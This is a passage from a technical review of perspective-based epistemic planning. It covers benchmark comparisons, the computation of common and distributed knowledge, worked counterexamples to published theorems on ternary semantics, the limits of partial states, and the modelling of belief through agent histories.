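In Corridor with three agents, the literal-based planner needed 54 yes-or-no variables at depth 1 and 18,702 at depth 5. At depth 5, preparing the problem before the search took 25.7 of its 29.5 seconds. The perspective planner used the same 15 variables at every depth, but its time in Grapevine still rose by roughly 60 to 75 per cent with each extra level. Nearly all of that time went into function calls.

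The differences are large, but the problems are small. In Corridor, neither planner generated more than 21 states in any run, so the experiments mostly compare the computation needed to represent knowledge and barely test the search. Muise and colleagues also designed their planner for belief, which is harder to track than knowledge. Hu and colleagues consider that planner a suitable baseline because agents in these problems never hold false beliefs, but it still does computation that the perspective planner avoids.

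The perspective planner sometimes had to search more. In Grapevine with four agents, eight goals and depth 3, it generated 270 states, while the literal-based planner generated 14. It was still about 200 times faster because each state took so little time to check. One likely reason for the wider search is that most methods for estimating the distance to a goal need the whole problem written in a planning language, and the perspective functions hide part of it.

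The choice of baseline also matters, because increasing the depth puts a planner that lists nested literals at its greatest disadvantage. Hu and colleagues did not run planners that keep possible-worlds models. They acknowledge that one of these avoids the exponential growth with depth, though it slows down as plans get longer. The results therefore show a clear advantage over literal lists on deep queries, but not how much faster the perspective planner is than one that builds worlds.

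Hu's thesis includes a newer comparison with the literal-based planner, using an extension of the perspective model to beliefs, so both planners now do the same kind of task. In Corridor with three agents and depth 5, the extended planner took 0.05 seconds and the literal-based planner took 45.6 seconds. With five or seven agents at that depth, the literal-based planner timed out, while the extended planner took less than 0.1 seconds.

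The Grapevine results were more mixed. With eight agents, two goals and depth 2, the extended planner took 0.33 seconds and the literal-based planner took 482. But the extended planner ran out of memory on three of the twelve problems, all of which the literal-based planner solved, one of them in 11 seconds. On a fourth, it took 53 seconds, compared with 12 for the literal-based planner. Hu attributes the failures to the number of possible actions and the lack of a good search heuristic. Eight agents can move, share or lie about their own secrets, and pass on anyone else's, which gives up to 80 possible actions at each step. The planner's heuristic counted the goals not yet achieved, which led it away from plans in which the number of unmet goals has to rise before it falls.

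## The common perspective: a fixed point of shared local information

A planner calls one perspective function for each nested knowledge operator. Common knowledge has infinitely many nested levels, so evaluating it one level at a time would never finish. Hu and colleagues' planner instead handles all the group's members together. It keeps only what they all see, applies their perspective functions to what is left, and repeats until nothing changes.

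For a group G and a state s, let F(s) contain every variable that all members of G see, with its value:

F(s) = the intersection of f_i(s) for all i in G.

Two members can never see different values for the same variable, because each perspective is part of the same state. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start with t = s.
2. Compute f_i(t) for each member and intersect the results to get F(t).
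3. If F(t) = t, stop. Otherwise replace t with F(t) and go back to step 2.

The partial state that remains is the group's common perspective. A statement is common knowledge in the group if the common perspective is enough to determine that it is true. The loop resembles the one that finds the greatest fixed point over possible worlds, but removes variables from one state instead of worlds from a model.

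### Why Ben has to see Ada

In the earlier example, Ada stands behind Ben, and the state contains a (Ada is in the room), b (Ben is at the table), the coin and the card. In a second case, Ada sits opposite Ben. She still sees everything, but Ben now sees her too.

| | Ada stands behind Ben | Ada sits opposite Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's perspective | a, b, coin, card | a, b, coin, card |
| Ben's perspective | b, coin | a, b, coin |
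| Left after round 1 | b, coin | a, b, coin |
| Ada's perspective of what is left | none | a, b, coin |
| Ben's perspective of what is left | b, coin | a, b, coin |
| Left after round 2 | none | a, b, coin |

When Ada stands behind Ben, the first round keeps the coin because both of them see it, but removes a because Ben does not see her. What is left no longer determines whether Ada is in the room, so her perspective of it is empty, and the second round removes everything. Nothing about the coin is therefore common knowledge, although both of them know that it shows heads and Ada knows that Ben knows this.

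When Ada sits opposite Ben, both functions leave the set {a, b, coin} unchanged, so the coin's face is common knowledge but the card is not. This stable set contains the two people as well as the coin, so it resembles Barwise's shared environment, except that the planner computes it from the separate perspectives.

### The number of rounds

Each f_i(t) is part of t, so F(t) is too. A round either returns t unchanged, which ends the procedure, or removes at least one variable. If s has n variables, the procedure ends within n rounds. When some variables survive, at most n − 1 rounds remove variables, and one more confirms that the result is stable. When none survive, at most n rounds remove them all, and an empty state needs no further check.

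Some situations come close to this limit. Suppose Ada and Ben sit facing each other over four pages written in code. Ada can read pages 2 and 4 without help, and Ben can read pages 1 and 3. Page 4 contains the key Ada needs for page 3, page 3 contains the key Ben needs for page 2, and page 2 contains the key Ada needs for page 1. Ada can therefore read all four pages, and Ben can read all but page 4.

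The first round removes page 4. Ben cannot tell whether that page gives Ada a key, and therefore whether she can read page 3, so the second round removes page 3. The third round removes page 2 because Ben needed page 3 to read it, and the fourth removes page 1. The fifth confirms that only the presence of the two people is common knowledge. The process takes five rounds for six variables, and each extra page in the same pattern adds another.

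With m members, each round takes m function calls. If each call makes one pass over at most n variables, the computation takes at most m × n² steps, or 4,500 for five agents and thirty variables. Hu and colleagues multiply this bound by the number of goals and the number of states the search generates. Common knowledge therefore adds only polynomial time per state, but the search can still be long.

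### Why the result equals unlimited nesting

Hu and colleagues prove that the procedure stops. Their conditions on perspective functions also imply that it gives the same answer as infinite nesting, though they do not prove this.

A chain is any finite sequence of members, with repeats allowed. We follow a chain by applying the first member's function to s, the second member's function to the result, and so on. A variable passes unlimited nesting if it remains in the result of every chain. Let c be the common perspective.

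Every chain preserves all of c. Since F(c) = c, each member's perspective of c contains all of c, so f_i(c) = c. Because c is part of s, monotonicity implies that f_i(c), which equals c, is part of f_i(s). Applying another member's function f_j to both sides shows that c is part of f_j(f_i(s)), and the same step works for every longer chain.

The converse is that a variable outside c fails in some chain. Applying every member's function to s once, in any order, gives a set g(s). The input to each f_i is part of s, so by monotonicity its output is part of f_i(s). Later functions can only remove variables, so g(s) is part of f_i(s) for every member i, and therefore of F(s).

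F is also monotone, because it is an intersection of monotone functions. A second pass through the group therefore gives a result inside F(F(s)), a third gives one inside F(F(F(s))), and so on. Once the number of passes equals the number of rounds the procedure takes, the result lies inside c. Together these passes form one long chain, so any variable that survives every chain survives this one and must be in c.

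The proof shows that one chain is enough, so a planner could skip the intersections and call the members' functions in rotation until a full pass changes nothing. Similarly, Burigana and colleagues show that one string naming each agent once determines common knowledge when the order of the agents makes no difference. Here the order can matter, and the chain may have to name each agent several times.

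It also follows that each member can work out the common perspective alone. Ada's perspective lies between c and s. Because F is monotone, running the procedure on her perspective gives a result inside c, and since c itself survives every round, the result is exactly c. The same argument applies to Ben. In the second column of the table, Ada starts with the card and Ben without it, and both end with {a, b, coin}.

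When the iteration runs over possible worlds, round k leaves exactly the worlds where "everyone knows" holds to depth k. When it runs over variables, a round can remove a variable too early, so the iteration agrees with unlimited nesting only at the end. Suppose two lamps are lit, and Ann can read a poster across the street as long as at least one of them is. Bob and Cat stand next to the poster and can always read it, but Bob sees only the first lamp and Cat only the second. Everyone can see where the others are.

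Both lamps drop out in the first round, because neither is visible to all three. In the second round Ann's perspective no longer contains the poster, so the poster drops out too. Yet at depth 2 everyone still knows that everyone can read it, since Bob knows from the first lamp that Ann can, and Cat knows it from the second. Nesting fails at depth 3, because Bob cannot see the second lamp and so does not know that Cat knows that Ann can read the poster. The procedure correctly removes the poster, but one round too early. A planner that needs "everyone knows" to a fixed depth should therefore check the chains of that length instead of stopping the loop after that many rounds.

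So repeating the intersection keeps everything that appears in all the nested perspectives, but those perspectives can themselves be incomplete. Suppose a screen outside the room also shows the coin, so Ada can see it wherever she is. Ben, with his back to her, then knows that she sees it. But the original function gives Ada an empty perspective whenever a is missing, so the coin is absent from f_a(f_b(s)) before any repetition. This kind of loss comes from how partial states and functions represent the situation. In this case, the modeller can fix it by having Ada's function return the coin whether or not a is present.

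### Pooling what the members see

For distributed knowledge, the planner takes the union of the perspectives instead of the intersection, and one pass is enough. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024) prove in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* that the union meets the same three conditions as a single agent's perspective function, so the group behaves like one agent who sees whatever any member sees.

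Let U(s) be the union of the group's perspectives on s. Only the condition U(U(s)) = U(s) needs an argument. Anything member i sees in s is also in U(s), so by monotonicity i still sees it when looking only at U(s). This holds for every member, so U(U(s)) contains all of U(s). It contains nothing else, because a perspective never adds anything.

The intersection fails this condition. In the first column of the table, applying it once leaves {b, coin} and applying it again leaves nothing. Intersecting can remove what a member's view depends on, whereas pooling keeps it. If Ben does not see Ada, the union still contains a, so her view of the coin is preserved.

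An example in Hu's thesis illustrates both common and distributed knowledge. Two boxes contain the numbers 4 and 6, and each of two agents peeks into a different box. Each agent sees who is peeking where but not the other's number. The intersection of what they see contains only the facts about who is peeking, and a second round leaves it unchanged, so these facts are common knowledge. The union is the whole state, so the agents have distributed knowledge that the numbers multiply to 24, although neither knows this individually.

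### Storing common knowledge as a variable

A planner that lists nested facts can also store common knowledge as a separate variable. *A Lightweight Epistemic Logic and its Application to Planning* (Cooper, Herzig and colleagues, 2021) does this with a joint-seeing variable, JS p, which is true when all the agents jointly see whether p. With one fact and two agents, a list up to depth 2 has seven variables, p and six seeing facts. JS p is an eighth, and it also covers all greater depths.

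A public announcement can make JS p true, but private conversations cannot do so for a larger group. In the gossip problem with n ≥ 4 friends, Herzig reports that E^k holds for all the secrets after a minimum of (k + 1) × (n − 2) calls. Six friends need 8 calls for depth 1 and 44 for depth 10, and no number of calls gives them common knowledge.

A stored variable can outlast the situation that produced it. If people hear an announcement in a hall and then go home, JS p can stay true, whereas a common perspective computed from what they see at home would not include the announcement unless the state recorded that they had heard it. But storing the variable requires extra rules for each action. If Ada leaves the table before someone turns the coin over, an action has to switch off the joint-seeing variable, while the perspective functions give the new answer without a special rule. JS p also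 covers only the set of all agents. Five people form 26 groups of two or more, so a planner that stored common knowledge for each group would need 26 variables per fact. The intersection can be computed for any group when needed.

Perspective functions can also use stored seeing facts. In the encoding by Hu and colleagues, agent i's perspective contains p if S_i p or JS p is true. But the perspective omits the variable that made p visible, so applying the function again would remove p, which breaks the condition on repeated application. Hu's thesis corrects this for ordinary seeing by keeping S_i p in the perspective along with p. The perspective must also keep JS p, or the second round of the procedure would remove a fact that is supposed to be common knowledge.

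For facts that are always common knowledge, the modeller has a simpler option, which is to write every member's function so that it always returns them. These facts then remain after every round. Big Brother Logic, the camera logic described earlier, treats the cameras' positions and angles of view this way.

### Two cameras

Hu and colleagues also tested common knowledge with the two facing cameras from the previous section, each with a 90-degree angle of view. The first camera is at (5, 5) facing north-east, and the second is at (15, 15) facing south-west. Only the first can move. Three objects lie on the same diagonal at (1, 1), (10, 10) and (19, 19), and a camera learns an object's value by seeing the object.

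At the start, both cameras see the middle object and each other, so the object's value is already common knowledge. The planner confirmed this in 0.002 seconds. It is also common knowledge that the first camera sees the object at (19, 19), because this follows from the positions and directions in the common perspective. The second camera, however, faces away from that object and does not know its value.

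The object at (1, 1) is behind the first camera. To see it, the camera moves two units west and two units south, twice, which brings it to the object's position. Five of the goals lead to a plan of this length, and the planner generated 115 states for each.

| Goal | Total time |
|---|---|
| The first camera knows the value at (1, 1) | 0.009 s |
| The first camera knows that the second knows it | 0.017 s |
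| Both know the values at (1, 1) and (10, 10) | 0.020 s |
| The first camera knows that the two have distributed knowledge of all three values | 0.028 s |
| The values at (1, 1) and (10, 10) are common knowledge | 0.037 s |

The planner made 232 function calls for each goal, so the differences in running time come from how long each call took. Common knowledge took nearly twice as long as "everyone knows" for the same two objects. This fits the procedure, which needs at least one more round to confirm that the intersection is stable.

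The cameras face each other throughout the plan, so whatever both see is common knowledge. The two goals would differ if the cameras stood side by side looking at the same object, because neither would see which way the other was facing. The group also has only two members, so the timings are little guide to how running time grows with group size.

### Five friends

In the social-network problem, everyone can know a fact without it being common knowledge. The network is the same as before: Ann is friends with Bob, Cat and Dan; Eve is friends with Bob and Dan; and Cat is friends with Dan. The planner can post each of three messages on any of the five pages.

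If Ann and Bob are friends and a message appears on Bob's page, they both see the message and both pages. This set is stable, so a single post makes the message common knowledge between them. The planner found a one-step plan for a common-knowledge goal of this kind in 0.009 seconds, compared with 0.006 seconds for the goal that both know the message, and generated 16 states in each case.

Hu and colleagues' planner found no plan for two people who are not friends, such as Ann and Eve. After a post on Bob's page, both know the message but, as the previous section explained, neither knows that the other does. The first round of the procedure leaves the message and the pages of Bob and Dan, their two mutual friends. It removes Ann's and Eve's own pages because neither can see the other's. Both perspectives of what is left are therefore empty, and so is the common perspective. The planner established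 that no plan exists by searching all 216 states in 1.05 seconds. There are 6 × 6 × 6 states because each of the three messages can be on one of five pages or not yet posted.

Common knowledge between pairs does not imply common knowledge in a larger group. After a post on Bob's page, the message is common knowledge between Ann and Bob and between Bob and Eve. For all three, the first round leaves only Bob's page and the message, and the second leaves nothing, so the message is not common knowledge among them. But Ann, Cat and Dan are all friends with one another, so a post on any of their pages becomes common knowledge among the three.

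The result for Ann and Eve depends on the perspective function that Hu and colleagues chose. People in this network can also view their friends' friend lists, so Ann could find Eve on Bob's list and infer that Eve can read his page, and Eve could infer the same about Ann. If the state contained each entry on Bob's list as a variable, and the perspective function let anyone on the list see his whole page, including the list, then Ann's and Eve's functions would both leave that page unchanged. The same planner could then make the message common knowledge between them with a single post.

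## What a single partial state cannot hold

Every perspective in this model, including the common perspective, is a partial state, which either gives a variable's value or leaves the variable out. A partial state therefore cannot represent disjunctive knowledge, such as Ada's knowledge that one of two switches is on when she does not know which. The planner loses this knowledge when it records what Ada knows. Separately, when the planner later answers a question from a partial state, its fast evaluation rules sometimes give a wrong answer even though the partial state contains enough information for the right one.

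### Sets of worlds and lists of values

Suppose Ada knows that exactly one of two switches, p and q, is on, but can't see either. She considers two worlds possible, one with only p on and one with only q on. A partial state keeps a variable only if its value is the same in every world she considers possible. Both switches differ between these two worlds, so her partial state is empty, as it would be if she knew nothing.

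Niveau and Zanuttini, in *Efficient Representations for the Modal Logic S5*, represent what a single agent knows as a non-empty set of possible worlds. Three yes-or-no variables give 8 worlds, and so 2^8 − 1 = 255 non-empty sets. In a partial state each variable is true, false or missing, so there are only 3^3 = 27 partial states.

| Yes-or-no variables | Possible worlds | Non-empty sets of worlds | Partial states |
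|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 255 | 27 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,535 | 81 |

With two variables, six sets of worlds have no partial state that represents them exactly. Two of them are "exactly one of p and q is on" and "p and q have the same value". The other four each rule out a single world, as "at least one of p and q is on" rules out the world where both are off. All six have to be represented by the same empty partial state.

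A partial state can record everything an agent knows about a single yes-or-no variable, but it can lose information about a variable with more values. If a parcel is at one of three post offices and the father learns that it is not at the third, he knows that it is at the first or the second. A partial state cannot record this, because it can only name one office or leave the variable out.

An agent in this model knows "p or q", for two separate variables, only if she knows p or knows q. If her partial state contains neither "p is on" nor "q is on", some way of filling in the missing values makes both false. Hu and colleagues point out that their planner still accepts "Ada knows p or q" as a goal. It can confirm the goal when Ada sees one of the switches on, but it cannot record her knowledge when she knows only that at least one is on.

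### Two muddy children

The muddy children puzzle shows why this limitation matters. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only children and both are muddy. After their father says that at least one of them is muddy, Bob says he doesn't know whether he is. Ann can then infer that she is muddy, because if she were clean, Bob would have known that he was muddy.

A partial state can describe everything Ann knows about the mud before and after Bob's answer. Before it, her partial state contains "Bob is muddy", and afterwards it also contains "Ann is muddy". To make that update, the planner would have to work out what Bob would have known if Ann had been clean, but it stores only the real state, in which she is muddy. If it applies Bob's function to Ann's partial state from before the answer, the result contains nothing about mud, because Bob sees only Ann's forehead and her partial state has no value for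 that variable.

Trying both values for the missing variable does not help. If the planner assumes that Ann is clean, Bob sees her clean forehead but still considers it possible that he is clean too, because no perspective contains the father's statement that at least one child is muddy. That statement corresponds to one of the six sets that a partial state cannot hold. It is common knowledge after the announcement, but the common perspective contains nothing about mud because Ann and Bob each see only the other's forehead. Adding a variable for "the father has spoken" would not be enough, because the planner fills in each missing variable independently and would still try the world where he has spoken and both children are clean.

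### Complete and ternary semantics

Even when a partial state holds all the relevant information, the planner needs a rule for questions that mention missing variables. Hu and colleagues give two such rules.

Under the complete semantics, the planner takes agent i's perspective f_i(s) and fills in the missing variables in every possible way. Agent i sees whether φ is true if φ has the same truth value in all the resulting complete states. This corresponds to a Kripke model in which i's links lead to every complete state that agrees with her perspective. The drawback is that the number of complete states grows exponentially with the number of missing variables, and a continuous variable gives infinitely many.

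The ternary semantics avoids trying out values. It gives each formula the value 1 (true), 0 (false) or 1/2 (unknown) in a state t, which may be partial:

- A basic statement gets 1 if it is true in t, 0 if it is false, and 1/2 if it needs a variable that t lacks.
- "Not φ" gets 1 minus the value of φ.
- "φ and ψ" gets the smaller of the two values, so "φ or ψ" gets the larger.
- "i sees the variable v" gets 1/2 if t lacks v or i's own variable. Otherwise it gets 0 if f_i(t) lacks v, and 1 if f_i(t) contains it.
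- "i sees whether φ" gets 1/2 if φ gets 1/2 in t or if t lacks i's own variable. Otherwise it gets 0 if φ gets 1/2 in f_i(t), and 1 if φ gets 0 or 1 there.
- "i knows φ" gets the smaller of the values of φ and "i sees whether φ".

The planner replaces f_i(t) with the group's union perspective for distributed knowledge and with its common perspective for common knowledge. Hu and colleagues give the running time as the length of the formula multiplied by its depth.

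### Logical separability

The rules for "not" and "and" come from a method that Hector Levesque proposed in 1998 for answering questions from incomplete databases. As *On the Expressiveness of Levesque's Normal Form* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2008) describes it, the database is a consistent set of literals, and every query gets 1, 0 or 1/2. An answer of 1 or 0 is always right. An answer of 1/2 may mean that the database leaves the question open, or that the method missed an answer that follows from the database.

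For example, suppose the database contains p and "not r" but neither q nor "not q". The query is "if p then q, and if q then r". Together the two parts imply "if p then r", which is false here, so the right answer is 0. But each part depends on q and gets 1/2, so the query gets 1/2 too. If we add "if p then r" as a third part, the query's meaning stays the same but the answer becomes 0.

Levesque's condition for avoiding such cases is logical separability. A set of formulas is logically separable if any consistent set of literals that contradicts the formulas taken together also contradicts one of them alone. The set {p, q} is logically separable, but {p, not p} is not, because its members contradict each other even with no literals added, while neither is contradictory alone. The two conditionals above are not separable either, since p and "not r" together contradict the pair but neither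 conditional alone. Levesque proved that his method never misses an answer if the query applies "and" only to logically separable sets.

Every formula without quantifiers has an equivalent of this kind. A program can find it by writing the formula as a list of clauses and repeatedly adding clauses that follow from combining two others, as "if p then r" did above. Liu and Lakemeyer show that the result is very unlikely to have polynomial size in every case. They also refute Levesque's conjecture that every formula with quantifiers has such an equivalent. For example, given the statement that a relation is transitive, the procedure keeps generating longer clauses forever.

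### Four tests by hand

Hu and colleagues adapted Levesque's results to knowledge and published these theorems about their ternary rules:

- Soundness: for every formula and every state, partial or complete, a formula that gets 1 is true under the complete semantics and one that gets 0 is false.
- Completeness: the rules return 1 for every true formula and 0 for every false one, provided that whatever stands inside a seeing operator is logically separable and contains no further seeing operator.
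- In complete states, soundness and completeness also hold for nested seeing operators, and for group operators.

Hu repeats the theorems in the 2025 thesis, but they do not hold as stated. This can be checked in a few steps on small examples.

Before Amina opens the box, she knows that the coin in it either shows heads or does not. In the complete state, "heads or not heads" has the value 1. The coin is missing from her perspective, so "heads" and "not heads" both have the value 1/2 there, and so does the disjunction. "Amina sees whether 'heads or not heads' is true" therefore gets 0, although the complete semantics makes it true. Hu and colleagues introduced the complete semantics partly because a simpler rule made agents fail to see such tautologies, and the ternary rules have the same problem.

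This contradicts the soundness theorem, which covers every formula. The proof relies on the claim that if φ gets 1/2 in an agent's perspective, then some way of filling in the missing variables makes φ true and another makes it false. That claim fails for tautologies, which are true however the variables are filled in.

Restricting the theorem to logically separable formulas would exclude this case, but not the next one. Ann cannot see her own forehead in any state, so she never knows that she is muddy, and under the complete semantics she knows that she does not know it. The ternary rules assign 1 to "Ann does not know that she is muddy" in the complete state. In her perspective, however, they assign 1/2 to "Ann is muddy", to "Ann sees whether she is muddy", and to "Ann does not know that she is muddy". They then assign 0 to "Ann knows that she does not know that she is muddy".

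"Ann sees whether she sees her own forehead" also gets 0 when it should be true. This formula contains no conjunction, so the error does not arise because "knows" abbreviates a conjunction, which may not be logically separable. The theorem about nested seeing operators covers this formula, so the theorem is false as stated.

The third test reuses the card that Ben holds so that only he can see its face. Ada knows that he can see it, but the card's value is missing from her perspective, so "Ben sees the card" gets 1/2 there, and "Ada sees whether Ben sees the card" gets 0.

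In the fourth test, the rules wrongly give 1 to "Ada knows that Ben sees the page". Ada sees Ben and a coded page, which Ben can read only if he has the key. He has it in his pocket, so "Ben sees the page" gets 1 in the complete state. Ada cannot see the key, so her perspective contains only Ben and the page. Ben's function applied to that perspective omits the page, so the statement gets 0 there. Since 0 is a settled value, Ada counts under the rules as seeing whether Ben sees the page, and as knowing that he does.

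| Query | Ternary rules | Complete semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Amina sees whether the coin shows heads or does not | 0 | true |
| Ann knows that she does not know that she is muddy | 0 | true |
| Ada sees whether Ben sees the card in his hand | 0 | true |
| Ada knows that Ben sees the page, with the key out of her sight | 1 | false |

All three wrong zeros arise because the rule for seeing turns a value of 1/2 into 0. In an agent's perspective, 1/2 means only that the rules could not settle the statement, while the resulting 0 means that the agent cannot tell whether it is true. This conversion is valid only if the rules settle everything that her perspective determines. Levesque's theorem guarantees this for logically separable formulas about variables, so the ternary rules are exact for a single seeing operator in front of such a formula, as long as the planner starts from a complete state.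 The guarantee does not extend to statements about what someone sees, because who sees a variable may be clear even when its value is not.

The wrong 1 arises because a perspective can omit a variable for two reasons: Ben may be unable to see the page, or the state may lack the information needed to tell whether he can. Hu and colleagues rely on a lemma that adding variables to a state never changes a 0 or a 1. This holds only if an agent's own variable always determines what that agent sees. The wall example in Hu's thesis breaks this condition in the same way. The function correctly leaves the ball out of what the first camera sees the second one seeing, but the ternary rules return 1 for "the first camera knows that the second sees the ball". For queries with no negated knowledge, the planner can avoid this error by also requiring the statement to get 1 in the agent's perspective.

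Hu and colleagues' camera results do not fit the rules as printed. They report that the two cameras initially have common knowledge that the first one sees the object at (19, 19), although the second faces away from it and does not know its value. Under the printed rules this evaluates to 0, because the object's value is missing from the common perspective. Their planner needed six moves to let the first camera see that object without the second being able to tell, but under the printed rules this goal already holds before the first move. The program presumably determines who sees an object from positions and directions alone, as the complete semantics would. In their later paper on common belief, however, Hu and colleagues restate the same rules and add that the two semantics agree on logically separable formulas, a class that excludes tautologies and contradictions.

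This matters most when a planner must ensure that an agent does *not* know something. In Corridor and Grapevine, some agents must not learn a secret. For a plain fact like that secret, a 0 is reliable as long as agents learn only by seeing, because an agent whose perspective lacks the secret cannot tell what it is. A 0 is much weaker evidence about nested knowledge. If the goal is that Ada must not be able to tell whether Ben sees the card, a planner that followed the printed rules would accept a plan that ends with Ada watching Ben look at the card. If the goal is that Ada *can* tell, the same wrong 0 makes the planner overlook a plan that works.

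### Repairs and their price

Careful evaluation cannot restore disjunctive knowledge that the partial state never held, so the modeller has to change what the variables stand for. For muddy children, Hu and colleagues suggest one variable for each possible number of muddy children, which with two children means 0, 1 and 2. The father's announcement removes the variable for 0, and the first round of no's removes the one for 1. Only 2 remains, so Ann knows that she is muddy. This gives the right answer, but the modeller has to work out that the kth round of no's removes the number k, which is the solution to the puzzle, and write that rule into the action.

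A variable for each remaining possibility also conflicts with the model's first condition, that an agent's perspective must be part of the state. The state would contain only the true number, but an unsure child's perspective would contain two numbers. Hu and colleagues therefore store the values an agent has ruled out. Suppose x can be 1, 2 or 3 and is actually 1. The state then contains "not 2" and "not 3". If Ada's perspective contains only "not 2", she knows that x is 1 or 3. If Ben's contains only "not 3", the union of their perspectives contains both exclusions, so they have distributed knowledge that x is 1.

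A variable with a thousand values now takes a thousand yes-or-no variables, and continuous variables can't be represented. Each exclusion also covers only one original variable, so exclusions can't express "exactly one of p and q". To store that, the planner needs an exclusion for each combination of values, which means one variable for every possible world.

This last encoding recovers everything in a model whose links mean "cannot tell apart". Agent i's function keeps a world excluded unless i's links lead to it from a world that the state does not exclude. The function meets all three conditions on perspectives. The loop for the common perspective removes exclusions until it leaves excluded only the worlds that no chain of links reaches from the actual world, which matches the standard definition of common knowledge. The encoding takes four variables for two muddy children, but the number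 doubles with each further yes-or-no fact, which is the growth that perspectives were meant to avoid.

A method that Héctor Palacios and Héctor Geffner published in 2009 needs much less computation for some problems. It plans for a single agent who starts with incomplete information and observes nothing along the way. Their translation stores conditional literals, and two are enough for Ada's switches: "if p was on at the start, q is off now" and "if p was off at the start, q is on now". The planner can also merge cases. If a lamp is lit now whether p was on or off at the start, the planner can conclude that it is lit.

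Thirty yes-or-no variables give 60 literals. If each literal can depend on one initial literal or on none, the planner needs 60 × 61 = 3,660 conditional literals. Harder problems need assumptions that combine several initial facts, and the number of conditional literals grows exponentially with the number of facts combined. In the worst case, each assumption has to describe the whole initial situation.

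The muddy children puzzle with several agents needs something close to that worst case. As Hu and colleagues describe it, Filippos Kominis and Geffner's 2015 planner records, separately for each possible initial state, how the situation would have developed and which states each agent could not have told apart. The records include the case where Ann is clean, so the planner can use Bob's answer. But the planner's running time grew exponentially with the size of the problem. The possible initial states and the effects of every action must also be common knowledge, which rules out secret peeks.

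Partial states were used earlier in planning, without perspective functions. Tran Cao Son and Chitta Baral's 0-approximation, from 2001, represents a single agent's knowledge by listing the facts she knows to be true and those she knows to be false, and updates the lists after each action. It cannot reason by cases. Suppose an action lights a lamp whichever position a switch is in, and its description has one conditional effect for each position. If the agent does not know the position, she can confirm neither condition, so the 0-approximation leaves the lamp's state unknown, although the lamp is lit in every world she considers possible.

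Hu and colleagues' planner avoids this error about the lamp itself because it applies actions to the complete state and then computes perspectives. The lamp is lit, and anyone who sees it knows that. But someone who watched the action without being able to see the lamp could also work out that it is lit, and her perspective does not contain that fact.

Other representations store sets of worlds without listing them. A binary decision diagram is a graph that tests one variable after another and ends in "true" or "false". If an odd number of thirty switches are on, the switches can be in more than 500 million combinations. A diagram with 59 tests describes all of these combinations, whereas the partial state is empty. Some sets still need very large diagrams.

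Niveau and Zanuttini represent statements about what one agent knows, such as "she knows p or she knows q". Each statement describes a collection of sets of worlds. They compare three formats, including their own "epistemic splitting diagrams", and in all three a program can check in polynomial time whether a given set of worlds satisfies a statement. Splitting diagrams can also express compactly that an agent knows φ and nothing more, if φ is given as a decision diagram. A partial state is the special case where φ is a list of literals. But negating a splitting diagram, or joining many with "and", can make the result exponentially larger. The work concerns a single agent, for whom every nested statement reduces to one without nesting. This does not hold for two agents.

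Another compromise stores disjunctions directly but limits how a program reasons with them. *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* notes that disjunctive knowledge may force a program to reason by cases. Under the paper's limited notion of belief, answering queries stays tractable when the formulas have no quantifiers.

### Queries a partial state can answer

If agents learn only by seeing the values of variables, a partial state is enough for questions about what one agent knows, such as whether Ada knows that the coin shows heads and the card is an ace. The ternary rules give exact answers to these questions if the statement is logically separable.

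If the nested function calls return yes for a chain such as "Ada knows that Ben knows that the coin shows heads", that answer is correct at any depth, because the functions are monotone. The same holds for common knowledge and the common perspective. A no is correct at depth 2 if, whenever Ben's function omits a variable, some way of filling in the missing values would hide that variable from him.

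Even with such functions, the answer "no" can be wrong at depth 3. Suppose Cat can read a poster across the street as long as at least one of two lamps is lit. Ann and Bob stand beside the poster. Ann sees that both lamps are lit and that Bob is looking at one of them, but not which. So she knows that Bob knows that Cat can read the poster. But Bob's perspective within Ann's contains neither lamp, so Cat's perspective within that does not contain the poster. Ann's knowledge of what Bob sees is disjunctive (he sees one lamp or the other), even though everyone here has learned things only by seeing.

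Questions about whether someone can see a thing that the asker cannot, or about an agent's knowledge of her own ignorance, need the complete semantics. Hu and colleagues note that the planner has to try values only for the missing variables that the query mentions. But in the coded-page example, the query mentions Ben and the page but not the key, so the planner must also try values for any missing variable that the perspective functions depend on. Ben's card requires at most 52 tries, one for each card in the pack. Twenty hidden yes-or-no variables that affect who sees what would require about a million.

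## Memory, false belief and common belief

A box contains the number 2. Ada looks inside and steps back, and then someone secretly lowers the number to 1. Perspective functions use only the current state, so the planner has no record of what Ada saw once she steps back. Most people would say she still believes the number is 2, but a perspective cannot represent this belief because it can never contain a false value.

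Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2023), in *Planning with Multi-Agent Belief Using Justified Perspectives*, gave the agents a memory by having the planner use a history, the sequence of states that a plan has passed through so far. An agent believes that an unseen variable still has the value she last saw, unless what she sees now contradicts it. Knowledge still requires seeing, so when Ada steps back she no longer knows the number but still believes that it is 2.

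If she looks again, she sees 1 and believes that instead. Hu and colleagues point out that such corrections are harder in planners that use possible worlds. In those planners, a false belief removes the agent's link to the actual world, and she needs special sensing or announcing actions to recover.

### Building an agent's history

The function that returns what agent i sees in a state keeps its three conditions but gets a new name, O_i. From it the planner builds the justified perspective J_i, which turns a history into the history that agent i believes in. It handles one variable v and one moment t at a time:

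1. Find the last moment, up to t, when agent i saw v. If there is none, v has no value for her.
2. Take the value that v had at that moment. If the history has a gap there, take the most recent earlier value, or else the first later one up to t.
3. If this differs from the value of v at t, put it into the state at t and apply O_i. If i would then see v, discard the value.
4. If no value is left, mark v as "none" instead of leaving it out.

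To check whether Ada believes a statement, the planner evaluates it in the last state of J_a, using the three-valued rules described earlier. For "Ada believes that Ben believes p", it applies Ben's function to the history Ada believes. That history can have gaps, so step 2 has to search. Hu proves that applying the same agent's function twice gives the same result as applying it once, so an agent who believes something also believes that she believes it.

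Memory lets an agent combine things she never saw together. Suppose x and y can each be 1 or −1. Ada sees x = 1 at one moment and y = 1 at the next, when she can no longer see x. She then believes that x + y is at least 0, although she never knew it.

The definition published in 2023 lacks step 3, which Hu's thesis adds and explains with a corridor of three rooms. Ada, Ben and Cat are in room 1, each sees only their own room, and Ben moves to room 2. Ada last saw Ben in room 1, but she would see him if he were still there, so the planner discards that value and her history now has none for Ben's location. Under the complete semantics she believes that he is in room 2 or room 3, but under the ternary rules she does not count as believing that he has left room 1, because a missing value cannot express "not room 1".

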